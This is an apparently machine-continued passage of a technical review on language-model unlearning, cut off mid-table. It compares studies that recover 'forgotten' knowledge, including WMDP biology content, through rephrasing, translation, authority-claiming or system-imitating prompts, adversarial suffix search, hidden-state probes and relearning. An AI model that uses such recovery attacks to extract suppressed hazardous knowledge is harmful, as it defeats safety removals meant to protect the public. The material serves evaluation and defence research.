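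Indirect questions may recover more than the rewordings in this study. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, in most of the models it tested, questions that require several steps of reasoning recovered more unlearned information than direct questions. This held for five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

### When the answer has the wrong format

A multiple-choice score can rise without any knowledge coming back. After RMU, Zephyr often produced something other than A, B, C or D. Only 37% of its replies to the original questions were in the right format, and 39% of those were correct. If every malformed reply counts as wrong, the model's accuracy is

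$$0.37 \times 0.39 \approx 14\%$$

which is well below guessing. An altered prompt that merely gets the model to answer with a letter more often will push this figure up.

One translation in the study raised the share of well-formed replies from 37% to 52%, and accuracy by the strict count from 14.3% to 17.6%. An evaluator using the strict count would have reported a recovery, even though the share of correct answers among well-formed replies fell from 39% to 34%.

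Jang and colleagues avoid this problem with two scoring methods. The first gives each malformed reply 25% credit, the average score from guessing. The second ignores the reply and checks which of the four letters the model scored highest. RMU scored about 30% on the original questions under both methods, and still scored about 30% under the second after the translation.

The 39% accuracy on well-formed replies is above chance, and Jang and colleagues see it as some evidence that RMU hides knowledge at the output. However, when the reply was malformed, the highest-scoring letter was correct only 25% of the time, so there was no sign of a hidden correct answer in those cases. The well-formed replies may come from the questions that RMU affected least.

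### Robust or just damaged?

A model that has lost much of its general ability will also resist attacks. Jang and colleagues raise this possibility for TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU+LAT, which all scored lower than their base models on the general questions. RepNoise is the clearest case, with 25.3% on the biology questions, almost exactly chance, and only 37.2% on the general ones. Its resistance is therefore weak evidence of targeted removal.

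However, the distinction between intact and damaged models is not always clear. Jang and colleagues count RMU, at 53.3%, among the methods that preserved general abilities, and RMU+LAT, at 50.1%, among those that did not. With 100 questions, the sampling error on each score is around five percentage points, so the test cannot separate the two. PB&J and RR are the best evidence for robustness without much damage, since they scored about 60% on the general questions and barely changed under attack.

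### Four methods on forty questions

Gupta and colleagues got much more alarming results with TOFU. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on all the invented authors, then had it unlearn two of them, who account for 40 questions. They compared NPO, RMU, SimNPO (NPO without the frozen reference model) and AltPO (NPO that also rewards plausible alternative answers). All four methods easily passed the usual test, with Forget Quality between 0.77 and 0.999.

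Gupta and colleagues then attacked the models with eight types of prompt, revising any prompts that failed. On average, 72.8% of replies counted as leaks for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU. The rate was 87.5% before unlearning, so the four methods reduced it by only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points.

Some of the recovery is certainly real. After unlearning with AltPO, the model output that an invented Kuwaiti author had won the Prix Goncourt, in a sentence that matched TOFU's answer almost word for word. After unlearning with NPO, it reproduced a long sentence about how another author's parents had shaped his style. A model trained only on the retain set would not produce either sentence. The recovery percentages are much less reliable than these examples.

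The judge gives each reply a score from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counts as a leak. A person checked ten replies for Gupta and colleagues and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the three disagreements, the judge gave 0.19 to a reply that plainly disclosed the fact. In the other two, it counted a false answer as a leak.

The threshold is only part of the problem, because the judge scored one false answer higher than either of the two near-verbatim disclosures above. TOFU's answer is that the author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model said that the father was a renowned architect and the mother a respected journalist, and the judge gave this reply 0.739. Raising the threshold enough to exclude this error would exclude those real leaks too.

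The sentence structure probably caused the judge's error, since the false reply contains 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the right order. Gupta and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlate strongly with word overlap ($r = 0.924$) and offer this as evidence that the judge is sound. But TOFU's answers are full sentences that repeat the author's name and much of the question, so a confident wrong answer can overlap heavily with the reference answer. The correlation may partly reflect both measures giving the same wrong answers high scores.

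Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate how often the judge errs, but the replies do show that it errs in both directions.

One of the eight prompt types adds little more to the plain question than a request for a factual answer. It scored between 77.5% and 82.5%, depending on the method. If the models leak this much when asked almost directly, clever phrasing can't account for most of the recovery. Either the unlearning had failed on ordinary questions and Forget Quality did not detect it, or the judge counted many answers as leaks when they were not. Running the same judge on replies to the unmodified questions would help settle this, but the study does not report that comparison.

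The four prompts that Gupta and colleagues class as rephrasing averaged 70.3%, the lowest of any group. Role-playing and completion prompts averaged about 80%, and prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions averaged 86.6%. The lowest single type was multiple choice, at 45% to 70%. In ORT, by contrast, more knowledge survived in multiple choice than in plain questions. The two studies probably did not test the same thing, because the one multiple-choice prompt in the human check offers no options to choose from.

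As an example of what an attack can recover, Gupta and colleagues give a reply in which the SimNPO model says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The reply received a perfect score, but anyone could guess the answer from his surname. A retain-only model might well give the same answer and get the same score.

Nobody attacked a retain-only model, so the remaining access is unknown. The table combines Gupta and colleagues' averages with a range of assumed scores for that model to show how much the result depends on its score.

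| Assumed score of a retain-only model | Access remaining after NPO | Access remaining after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 96% |
| 30% | 74% | 94% |
| 50% | 61% | 91% |
| 70% | 16% | 82% |

A score of 70% would be very high for a model that knows nothing about the authors, but it is hard to rule out because the judge accepts "architect" when the correct answer is "florist".

One of the study's results is modest evidence that guessing from names and nationalities does not explain all the leaks. If it did, the same questions should leak after every method, but leakage scores for the same question and prompt type were only weakly related across methods, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. A noisy judge would also weaken these correlations.

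The sample is also small, with 40 questions, all about the same two authors. One extra leak moves a prompt type's score by 2.5 points. The differences between NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are too small to rank them.

### The same design with a stricter judge

Rybak and colleagues used the adaptive design on a larger TOFU task, with 20 authors and 400 questions. Their judge counts a reply as a leak only if it contains the full name or a very close paraphrase, and it generally treated replies that scored around 0.8 as not leaked. They also report the judge's results for the plain question, which the other study does not. All figures are percentages of questions or replies that counted as leaks.

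| Method | Gupta and colleagues, under attack | Rybak and colleagues, plain question | Rybak and colleagues, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 74.7 | 2.0 | 60.0 |
| NPO | 72.8 | 4.8 | 36.3 |
| AltPO | 75.3 | 1.5 | 30.0 |
| RMU | 84.3 | 0.3 | 16.5 |

Rybak and colleagues attacked a one-billion-parameter model, so the studies differ in model as well as judge. Still, their search was extensive, and its recovery rates were lower for all four methods. The same judge scored both the plain question and the attack, so the rise in recovery from one to the other is good evidence that prompting matters.

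Part of the rise comes from drawing many answers rather than from revising the prompts. The SimNPO model leaked on 45% of the questions when it was sampled many times without any revision. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even an unlikely answer will turn up sooner or later.

Repeated attempts also give guesses more chances to succeed, particularly on multiple-choice questions. Rybak and colleagues recovered up to 93% of a 100-question sample from WMDP, for a model trained to say that it doesn't know. Their search stops as soon as the correct option has the highest probability. If a model without any knowledge picked one of four options at random for each new wording, the chance of hitting the correct one at least once in $n$ attempts would be

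$$1 - 0.75^n$$

This is 76% after five attempts and 94% after ten. The 93% is unlikely to be pure luck, because real models do not choose independently each time and attacks recovered much less from other methods (31% from GradDiff and 33% from SimNPO). But measuring how much of it is luck would require attacking a retain-only model in the same way.

Revision can also put the answer into the prompt. The second model sees the correct answer and is told not to reveal it, but sometimes does. In one printed example, the question is where the invented author Hina Ameen grew up, and the revised prompts mention Karachi, which is the answer. The judge counted the final reply as a leak, but it had missed that the unlearned model already named Karachi in reply to the plain question. The leak count therefore omits some real leaks because the judge is strict, and includes others that arise only because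 the search supplied the answer. In one of the WMDP examples, the revised prompt asks a different question from the original.

### Translation

Plain translation recovered almost nothing in Gupta and colleagues' study. They translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was almost identical for all four unlearning methods. By language, it was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

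Gupta and colleagues themselves note that this figure is not comparable with the 72.8% to 84.3% for English prompts. They scored replies to the translated prompts by word overlap, with a threshold of 0.3, instead of using the judge. A correct reply in Arabic shares hardly any words with a reference answer in English, and the study does not mention translating the references. It also does not report how the model answered the translated questions before unlearning. If the model could never answer them in Japanese, a score of zero is not evidence that it forgot anything.

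Skow and colleagues took models that had learned TOFU-style facts in one language and tested them, before unlearning, in up to 174 combinations of language and script. For Llama models, learning the facts raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.45 when only the question was in another language, but by 0.03 when the answer had to be in that language too. Many of the combinations involve languages with little training data, so the gain in German or Spanish is probably larger. Even so, Gupta and colleagues' figure may be low partly because the models never learned to use the facts in the other languages.

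To compare unlearning methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stopped each one as soon as it had removed at least 95% of the access in the language used for unlearning. The table shows the percentage of access left, with 0% set at the level of retain-only models. A negative number means the method pushed the answers below that level.

| Method | Language used for unlearning | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Worst language |
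|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.8 | 9.0 | 18.2 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 0.3 | 3.6 | −10.5 | 26.2 |
| RMU | −0.2 | 8.9 | 36.5 | 75.4 |

Translating only the question recovers little on average but more in the worst language, which matters because an attacker can try several. Unlearning carried over worst mostly to languages with little training data, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently difficult. Percentages are less reliable for languages in which the model had learned little to begin with, because the denominator of $R$ is small.

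Even a change of script can be enough to recover an unlearned answer. One model was trained to unlearn an invented author's genre using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 for that spelling, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in the usual Hindi script. This is an unusually pure case of the form-dependent bias of ORT, since the language and the meaning stay the same.

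Skow and colleagues found that running the unlearning in every language does more damage to retained facts and to the model's general ability in other languages. They propose running it only in a few languages whose hidden states best match those of the others. Compared with treating all choices of languages as equally good, this lowered the remaining access to unlearned material in the other languages by 8% to 27%.

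### Why RMU looks strong in one study and weak in another

Rephrasing barely changed the results for RMU in Jang and colleagues' tests, but RMU had the highest recovery rate in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Both findings can be correct, because the studies used RMU for different tasks.

WMDP tests broad knowledge from a model's original training, while TOFU tests a few facts learned in a short extra round of training. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) therefore treat WMDP as a test of removing a capability and TOFU as a test of cancelling the influence of particular training examples. They examined how 12 unlearning methods, including RMU, changed the weights of four models on three benchmarks. Each method's pattern of changes varied with both the model and the benchmark, so RMU's robustness is unlikely to be the same from one test to another.

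RMU also started from different points on the two benchmarks. On WMDP, it had lowered Llama 3's accuracy to 27%, close to guessing, before the attacks began. On TOFU, it had probably removed less knowledge than the other three methods to begin with. Its Forget Quality was 0.77, compared with 0.92 or more for the others. That gap means little by itself, because all four values are far above 0.05. But RMU was also well behind on the larger TOFU tasks, with 0.47 for ten authors and 0.58 for twenty, while the other three stayed at 0.92 or above.

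Scoring matters at least as much. Jang and colleagues score each answer letter as right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues' judge can give credit for a fluent but false sentence, which seems to have raised the attacker's score against RMU. The human check included three replies from the RMU model. In one, the model invented a list of programming books, and the judge correctly rejected it. In another, it named computer programming as a novelist's genre, and the judge counted this as a leak. The third was a general remark that anyone could have inferred from the question. None contains a specific fact that the model must have learned from TOFU. Under Rybak and colleagues' stricter judge, RMU was the second most resistant of seven methods on the same benchmark.

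Some evidence still counts against RMU. Skow and colleagues, who did use retain-only models, found that more of the unlearned knowledge remained accessible in other languages after RMU than after either alternative. RMU may work well on the kind of question it was trained on but carry over poorly to others, as it did with the reversed questions about the Challenger disaster.

### Searching for text to add

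Yuan and colleagues attacked ten versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, each trained with NPO to forget a different famous person from RWKU. They report recovering the deleted knowledge in 55.2% of the questions. However, they plot average ROUGE-L recall, which measures word overlap rather than a share of questions.

The score of 55.2 also includes what the models still knew without an attack. In the same paper's main results, Yuan and colleagues report that NPO models scored about 40 on RWKU, down from 77 before unlearning. The attack raised scores by at most 15.25 points. If the two sets of models are comparable, the attack restored about two-fifths of what NPO had removed, and most of the 55.2 came from knowledge the models had kept. There is no retain-only model for people this famous, so nobody knows what score would represent complete forgetting.

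The attack worked best when the search could use the exact test questions. It was weaker when the search had only other questions about the same person, or only questions about other people, but it still did better than fixed prompts written by GPT-4. Added text that helps with questions about several people is unlikely to work by hinting at the answers, so it is better evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning than a prompt written for one question.

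Yuan and colleagues also ran the search on the original model, as it was before unlearning, and then used the resulting text on the unlearned model. This worked nearly as well as searching on the unlearned model itself, and slightly better in one setting. Keeping the unlearned weights secret therefore offers little protection once the original weights are public, as they are for Llama 3. The result also suggests that NPO left much of the original model's way of producing these answers in place, since text found using the original model still triggers them in the unlearned one.

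## Why might deletion have to reach the model's internal representations?

One argument for acting inside the model starts from the variety of wordings. The case that Ye and colleagues make comes down to five steps:

1. People can ask for the same fact in an unlimited number of wordings, formats and languages.
2. Output-level unlearning works reliably only on forms close to its training examples.
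3. No finite training set can therefore protect against every form.
4. The concept behind all the forms is constant, and the model has to activate its internal trace of that concept to answer any of them.
5. Removing the trace would therefore block all the forms at once.

The ORT results support the second step, but the Challenger experiment weakens the third. In that experiment, training on a fuller set of questions also caused forgetting on some kinds of question outside the set, so a developer may not need to train on every form of question.

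The fourth step is the weakest, because a concept can keep the same meaning without leaving the same trace in the model each time. Ye and colleagues build on research like that of Geva, Bastings and colleagues, who traced a subject's attributes to the hidden state at the subject's last token. But a question about the novel set in the Overlook Hotel does not contain Stephen King's name, so the model has to identify him another way. RMU's sensitivity to the capital letter in "Challenger" also suggests that one concept can have several partly separate traces, and deleting the concept would then mean finding all of them.

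Even if every step of the argument holds, it supports internal deletion only as a means to a model that reveals nothing under any wording. By this argument, a developer who achieved that by training on outputs would not also need internal deletion. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to look inside the model: hidden states can contain an answer that the output never reveals.

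### A direction with no effect on the output

The theory covers the last step of the model's computation, from the final hidden state to the next token $Z$. The hidden state is $R = f(C)$, where the context $C$ is the prompt plus any tokens the model has already generated. The token scores are $WR + b$, where the decoder $W$ is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and $b$ is an offset. $S$ is the meaning of the correct answer, such as a novelist's genre.

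Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the hidden state along some direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, the output hardly responds to whatever information lies along $v$. Reisizadeh and colleagues call $v$ an $\varepsilon$-insensitive direction if

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_i\ |(Wv)_i - \lambda| \le \varepsilon$$

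For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and three possible next tokens: "historical", "crime" and "unknown". When a user asks for an invented novelist's genre, the earlier layers produce $R = (1, 2)$ for writers of historical fiction and $R = (1, -2)$ for crime writers. Unlearning leaves those layers alone and changes only the decoder, with $b = 0$ throughout:

$$W_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

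The table lists scores and probabilities in the order "historical", "crime", "unknown".

| Novelist's genre | Hidden state | Probabilities before | Scores after | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical fiction | (1, 2) | 72%, 1%, 27% | 1, 1, 3 | 11%, 11%, 79% |
| Crime | (1, −2) | 1%, 72%, 27% | −1, −1, 1 | 11%, 11%, 79% |

After unlearning, the output is the same for both kinds of novelist, so someone who sees only the output can do no better than guess the genre, while someone who can read the second coordinate of the hidden state gets every genre right. Here $v = (0, 1)$ and $W_{\text{after}}v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, so $\varepsilon = 0$.

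Reisizadeh and colleagues generalise this using mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. They split the hidden state's position along $v$ into $\mu_S$, the average position for answers with meaning $S$, and a remainder $\zeta$. They assume that $\zeta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$, independent of both the context and the answer, and derive two bounds:

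$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right) \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ spreads across different answers. The first bound depends on the layers before the decoder, and the second depends on the decoder. A decoder with $\varepsilon = 0$ would therefore reduce the information in the output to zero, no matter how much the hidden state held. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that suppressing an answer differs from erasing it.

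### The noise assumption

The theorem assumes that $\zeta$ is independent of the context and the answer, but its own description of the model makes $\zeta$ depend only on them, because the context fixes the hidden state. Both can be true only if $\zeta$ is constant, in which case $\tau = 0$ and the first bound divides by zero. The proof makes the same independence assumption about everything in the hidden state perpendicular to $v$. Taken literally, this means the prompt could affect the hidden state only through the meaning of the correct answer.

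The second bound is trivially true. The quantity it bounds, $I(S;Z \mid C)$, is the information $S$ adds about the next token for someone who already knows the context. The context alone fixes the next token's probabilities, so $I(S;Z \mid C) = 0$ for every decoder, even that of a model that answers every question correctly. The quantity therefore does not measure leakage.

Nor does $I(S;R)$ measure knowledge. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, for almost all settings of the weights, different prompts give different hidden states at the last position. This holds both for a randomly initialised model and after training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. The hidden state therefore identifies the prompt, which gives

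$$I(S;R) = I(S;C)$$

This value is the same before unlearning, after unlearning, in a retain-only model and in an untrained network. Mutual information counts everything that an unlimited reader could work out, even by reconstructing the question from the hidden state and then looking up the answer. Using the model's full output probabilities instead of the hidden state would not help, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to them.

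The definition of an insensitive direction survives, and so does a lemma in the appendix. In any context, moving the hidden state a distance $a$ along $v$ changes the next-token probabilities by at most

$$D_{KL} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 a^2$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the second column of $W_{\text{after}}$ were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.01. The two kinds of novelist are 4 apart along $v$, so their outputs could differ by at most 0.0008, which is practically invisible.

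A decoder can therefore mask a difference that is obvious in the hidden state. But this shows only that such masking is possible, and Reisizadeh and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$ in any unlearned model. A real decoder would also rarely have an exactly insensitive direction, because it has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions. Experiments are needed to find out whether unlearning leaves answers in the hidden states, and they should measure what a simple probe can extract.

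### What the probes found

Reisizadeh and colleagues froze each unlearned model and trained a new decoder for every layer to predict the correct answer from that layer's hidden states. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's own. They trained it on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set, then had it generate answers to the other 20%. They call this a generative probe because it produces text, whereas earlier probes picked one option from a list.

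The tests covered 20 of TOFU's authors, the news articles in MUSE, and the biology part of WMDP with the answer options removed. On TOFU, a separate model checked whether the written answer implied the correct one. On MUSE, the score was word overlap, and on WMDP, a language model graded answers from 1 to 4.

On TOFU, almost every unlearning method left more recoverable information in the hidden states than in the output. On MUSE, probes recovered article text at several layers, and probes in the last layers outscored the model's own answers. When asked what year a television presenter hosted a stag party, models answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, 2000 after SimNPO, and 2001 after SAM, which is NPO with an addition meant to resist relearning. A probe on layer 28 of each model gave the correct year, 2005. On WMDP, models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero at the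 output, but probes still recovered substantial content.

The table shows each model's output score and its score after a relearning test of 75 training steps. SURE is a method designed to survive compression of the weights.

| Method | TOFU questions | MUSE article text | MUSE questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 → 31.9 | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
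| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 → 22.4 | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| RMU | 17.4 → 26.4 | – | – |
| SURE | – | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 |
| SAM | – | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |

We can only claim that the hidden state holds knowledge missing from the output if the output really lacks that knowledge. On MUSE questions, the unlearned models still scored at least 60% of what they had scored before, so much of the knowledge still appeared in their answers. Less of it appeared when they continued article text. But a score of 0.0 means that the output shared practically no words with the real article, and any fluent news text would share some. Models with that score had probably lost the ability to continue the article sensibly, which is over-unlearning.

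Some models score higher after relearning than they did before unlearning, such as 78.9 against 56.3 for SimNPO. These models must have learned something new from the extra training, since its examples came from the same forget set as the test. Without a retain-only model that gets the same 75 steps, we can't tell from the table how much of the relearned knowledge is returning and how much is new.

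The TOFU score may also count answers as leaks too easily. When Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question, the leakage score after RMU was 96.7, up from 84.3 before unlearning. RMU cannot have added knowledge about the authors in the questions. Either more varied guesses included the right answer more often, or the scoring model marked some wrong answers as correct. The same model also scored the TOFU probes.

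### Why earlier probes found nothing in RMU

The researchers who introduced RMU trained linear probes on the model's hidden states to pick the correct option in WMDP questions, and the probes did poorly at every layer. Jang and colleagues confirmed this with Zephyr. Reisizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found RMU more vulnerable than its multiple-choice results suggested. Its accuracy on the original WMDP questions was 31.2%, lower than SimNPO's 41.6% and NPO's 42.5%, but the generative probe recovered much of the targeted knowledge from its hidden states.

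Their explanation is that a multiple-choice probe tests only one decision at one position. RMU can defeat the probe just by disrupting how the model ranks the four options at that position, so the information needed for a written answer may remain.

However, the generative probe is also linear, since it multiplies the hidden state by a single matrix. The two tests differ in other ways, which makes it hard to say that the generative probe is simply a more sensitive version of the linear one. The generative probe chooses from the whole vocabulary, and the model processes each word the probe writes before the probe chooses the next, so an early correct word can help with the rest. The probe also trains on hundreds of answers from the same field. The judge gives partial credit, which a fluent passage on the right subject might earn without the specific fact.

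Another kind of probe supports the earlier result. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer option and looked for a direction that separates correct options from wrong ones on questions the model could answer. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, this direction identified the correct option in 85% of cases before RMU and 39% afterwards, compared with 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. The probe still scored 75% on a control, so RMU had not simply broken it.

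The same thing happened with Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy fell from 85% to 36% after RMU and to 38% after NPO. On Zephyr it fell less, from 91% to 46% and 51%, so some recognition probably remained. The removal was also imprecise, since a Gemma model that had unlearned only computer security dropped from 91% to 68% on biology.

Dingeto's probe, like the earlier ones, tests whether a model recognises a correct option, so it cannot rule out that the model could still help write the answer. But it has a baseline of questions whose answers the model never knew, which the generative probes lack.

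### Can the probe supply the answer?

For the one-billion-parameter Llama model used for TOFU, a generative probe's decoder has about 260 million weights. The probe trains on 320 questions and answers about the same 20 authors as the test questions. If the training answers mention an author's historical novels, the probe could learn to connect the author's name with that genre and use this to answer a test question. The model would only need to pass the name along, which even a retain-only model would do.

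The obvious control is to train the same probe on a model trained only on the retain set. TOFU uses such a model for Forget Quality, but Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report probing one. Keeping some authors entirely out of the probe's training data would also help.

Work on ordinary models shows why these controls matter. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's own text output. The language model had not undergone unlearning, so a probe outperforming the output is not in itself a sign of suppression. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states were at most about three percentage points better than prompt features, such as the question's category, at predicting whether an answer would be correct.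 Without that comparison, the probe would have appeared to get much more of its information from the model's internal representations.

Ren and colleagues describe attacks that search for artificial input vectors that make a model output a deleted answer. Later work found that such vectors could also make a model output answers it had never been trained on, because the search itself put the information into the vectors.

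Three separately unlearned models gave three different wrong years, but probes on all three gave the right one, 2005. This is better evidence of remaining knowledge than an average score. A probe that had learned only what typical answers look like would have been unlikely to produce 2005, unless that year was common in its training answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues have probably found real knowledge in some hidden states, but their results do not show how much.

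### Two ways to fail

If the decoder ignores a direction for every prompt, no rewording can reveal the information stored along it. In the example above, any question that puts the genre in the second coordinate gets the same reply. A rewording works only if it makes the earlier layers put the genre somewhere the decoder does read. Rephrasing attacks therefore succeed because the suppression depends on the wording, not for the reason given in the theorem.

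Unlearning can fail in two ways, and each needs its own test. Knowledge may remain in the hidden states without ever affecting the output. Probes can find it there, and a relearning test may reconnect it with the output, but rephrasing the prompt cannot recover it. The model may also suppress the knowledge only for some wordings and use it normally for others, which rephrasing reveals.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports a controlled example of the first failure in a small network. Training had suppressed one feature at the output by pushing it below the threshold at which the output unit responds. The feature was still useful there, and restoring a single number from an earlier version of the network partly brought it back. The paper does not claim that unlearned language models work the same way.

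The ELM models that Jang and colleagues tested show the second failure. The unrelated text that restored much of their accuracy also let linear probes read the knowledge from the hidden states. The probes could not read it there when the model was given the original question, although the knowledge was still in the weights. A probe, like a rephrasing test, covers only the prompts that the evaluator runs, so a clean result on one wording does not rule out recovery with another.

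Ren and colleagues describe evidence for how such suppression could arise. Before unlearning, the hidden states for TOFU's forgotten, retained and never-seen authors are similar. After unlearning with gradient ascent or a related method, the states for the forgotten authors move far from the other two groups, which stay together. A model that had lost the forgotten authors would represent them like authors it had never seen, so this model seems instead to detect them and use this as a signal to answer badly. Adding a question about a forgotten author to an ordinary question makes the model fail the ordinary one too. If suppression depends on detecting the subject, a wording that avoids detection could still get the answer.

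### When users can only send prompts

If people can reach a model only through prompts, it is reasonable to judge unlearning by behaviour alone. Ren and colleagues think developers can even prefer suppression to removal if suppression meets their needs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels: suppressed behaviour, weakened representations and true forgetting. According to the paper, the first holds against users who can only send prompts under standard conditions. On this view, knowledge that no prompt can elicit does no harm, and the test that matters is whether rephrased prompts recover the unlearned knowledge.

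That defence covers the second failure only if the suppression holds for wordings the developer did not test. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) argues that anyone who can access a model only through such an interface should not claim to have removed knowledge from it without evidence from recovery tests.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, go further and want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict goal of matching a retrained model. By that standard, neither scrambling hidden states nor refusing to answer counts as unlearning, because a retrained model would do neither. They also point out that training data can leave behind a general skill. If a developer trained a model on unauthorised mathematical solutions, making it fail those problems would not remove the reasoning ability it gained from them.

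Hidden knowledge matters once someone can change the model's weights. A developer may release the model or fine-tune it later for another purpose. Ren and colleagues cite studies in which brief training on related, harmless data restored unlearned information. An outsider who has the weights can also train a probe to look for the knowledge in the model's internal representations.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025; not the Lee who introduced MUSE) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, with the control that the relearning scores above lack. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English only. They trained the first model to copy the second one's output probabilities on both languages until their outputs matched almost perfectly, so the first model appeared from its outputs to have forgotten Korean.

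They then trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster. The same happened when the task was to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The models were small and the deleted skills very broad, so the result may not carry over to a few facts about one novelist. But because the comparison model shows how fast a model learns from scratch, the result is strong evidence that models with nearly identical outputs can differ greatly in how much knowledge remains.

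A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to copy the English model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. Training on outputs can therefore produce a model without the hidden knowledge, as long as its weights did not contain that knowledge to begin with. RMU, which acts on hidden states, was not enough to remove the knowledge from existing models. Models unlearned with it relearned considerably faster than new models trained to copy their outputs.

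## How does deletion in a semantic embedding space work?

In *Align-then-Unlearn*, Spohn, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) describe the concept to delete with a short phrase, such as "Stephen King", instead of a list of questions and answers. A separate text encoder turns the phrase into a sentence embedding. They then train the language model until its hidden states no longer predict that the coming text will have a similar embedding. This is appealing because a sentence embedding should depend very little on wording. They published the work at a workshop and call the results initial in the abstract.

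The method alternates between two kinds of training. First, a small added network, the embedding prediction head, learns to predict the meaning of upcoming text from the language model's hidden states. Then the language model learns to produce hidden states from which the head no longer predicts the concept.

### Training the head

The head predicts the meaning of the next $k$ tokens together. At position $t$ in a training text, it takes the hidden state $h_t$ and outputs a vector $\hat e_t = g_\phi(h_t)$, where $\phi$ stands for the head's own weights. The text encoder $E$ reads the actual next $k$ tokens and supplies the reference $e_t = E(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+k})$. The loss is

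$$L_{align}(\phi) = 1 - \cos(\hat e_t, e_t), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

averaged over positions. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the head predicts $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the reference is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the cosine is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$ and the loss is 0.04.

Once the head works, its prediction after "The Shining is a novel by" should lie close to the embedding of "Stephen King". The same should hold after "The man who wrote The Shining is", because the likely continuations mean the same thing.

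### Training the model

In the second step, the head stays fixed and the language model's weights $\theta$ change. If $e^*$ is the embedding of the target phrase, the loss is

$$L_{unlearn}(\theta) = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\hat e_t, e^*) - \tau\big)$$

This is a hinge loss with threshold $\tau$. Suppose $\tau = 0.2$, the target is $(1, 0)$ and the head predicts $(0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine is 0.6, so the loss is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. If training changes the prediction to roughly $(0.1, 0.995)$, the cosine falls to 0.1, which is below $\tau$, so the loss is zero.

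Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a lower limit at which training stops. A passage about gardening, whose predicted embedding is already far from "Stephen King", gives a loss of zero and doesn't change the weights. But a zero loss doesn't protect the model's knowledge of gardening, because weight changes made for a passage about King can still affect it. Neither loss has a term for the retain set, so how well other knowledge is preserved depends largely on the threshold and on when the developer stops training.

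The hinge loss also addresses the squeezing effect, in which training lowers the probability of one answer and a rewording takes its place. "Stephen King", "King, the horror novelist" and "the author of Carrie" share few tokens, but a good encoder should place them close together, so the loss can penalise them all at once.

### Why the head needs retraining

The method is adversarial because training the head makes the concept easier to read from the hidden states, while training the model makes it harder. If the head were never retrained, the model could satisfy the hinge loss just by moving the information somewhere the head doesn't read.

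Suppose hidden states have three coordinates. Texts about King start with the state $(3, 0, 1)$ and all other texts have $(0, 0, 1)$. The head outputs two of the three coordinates, the target is $(1, 0)$, and $\tau$ is 0.2.

| Stage | State for texts about King | Coordinates the head reads | Cosine with the target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
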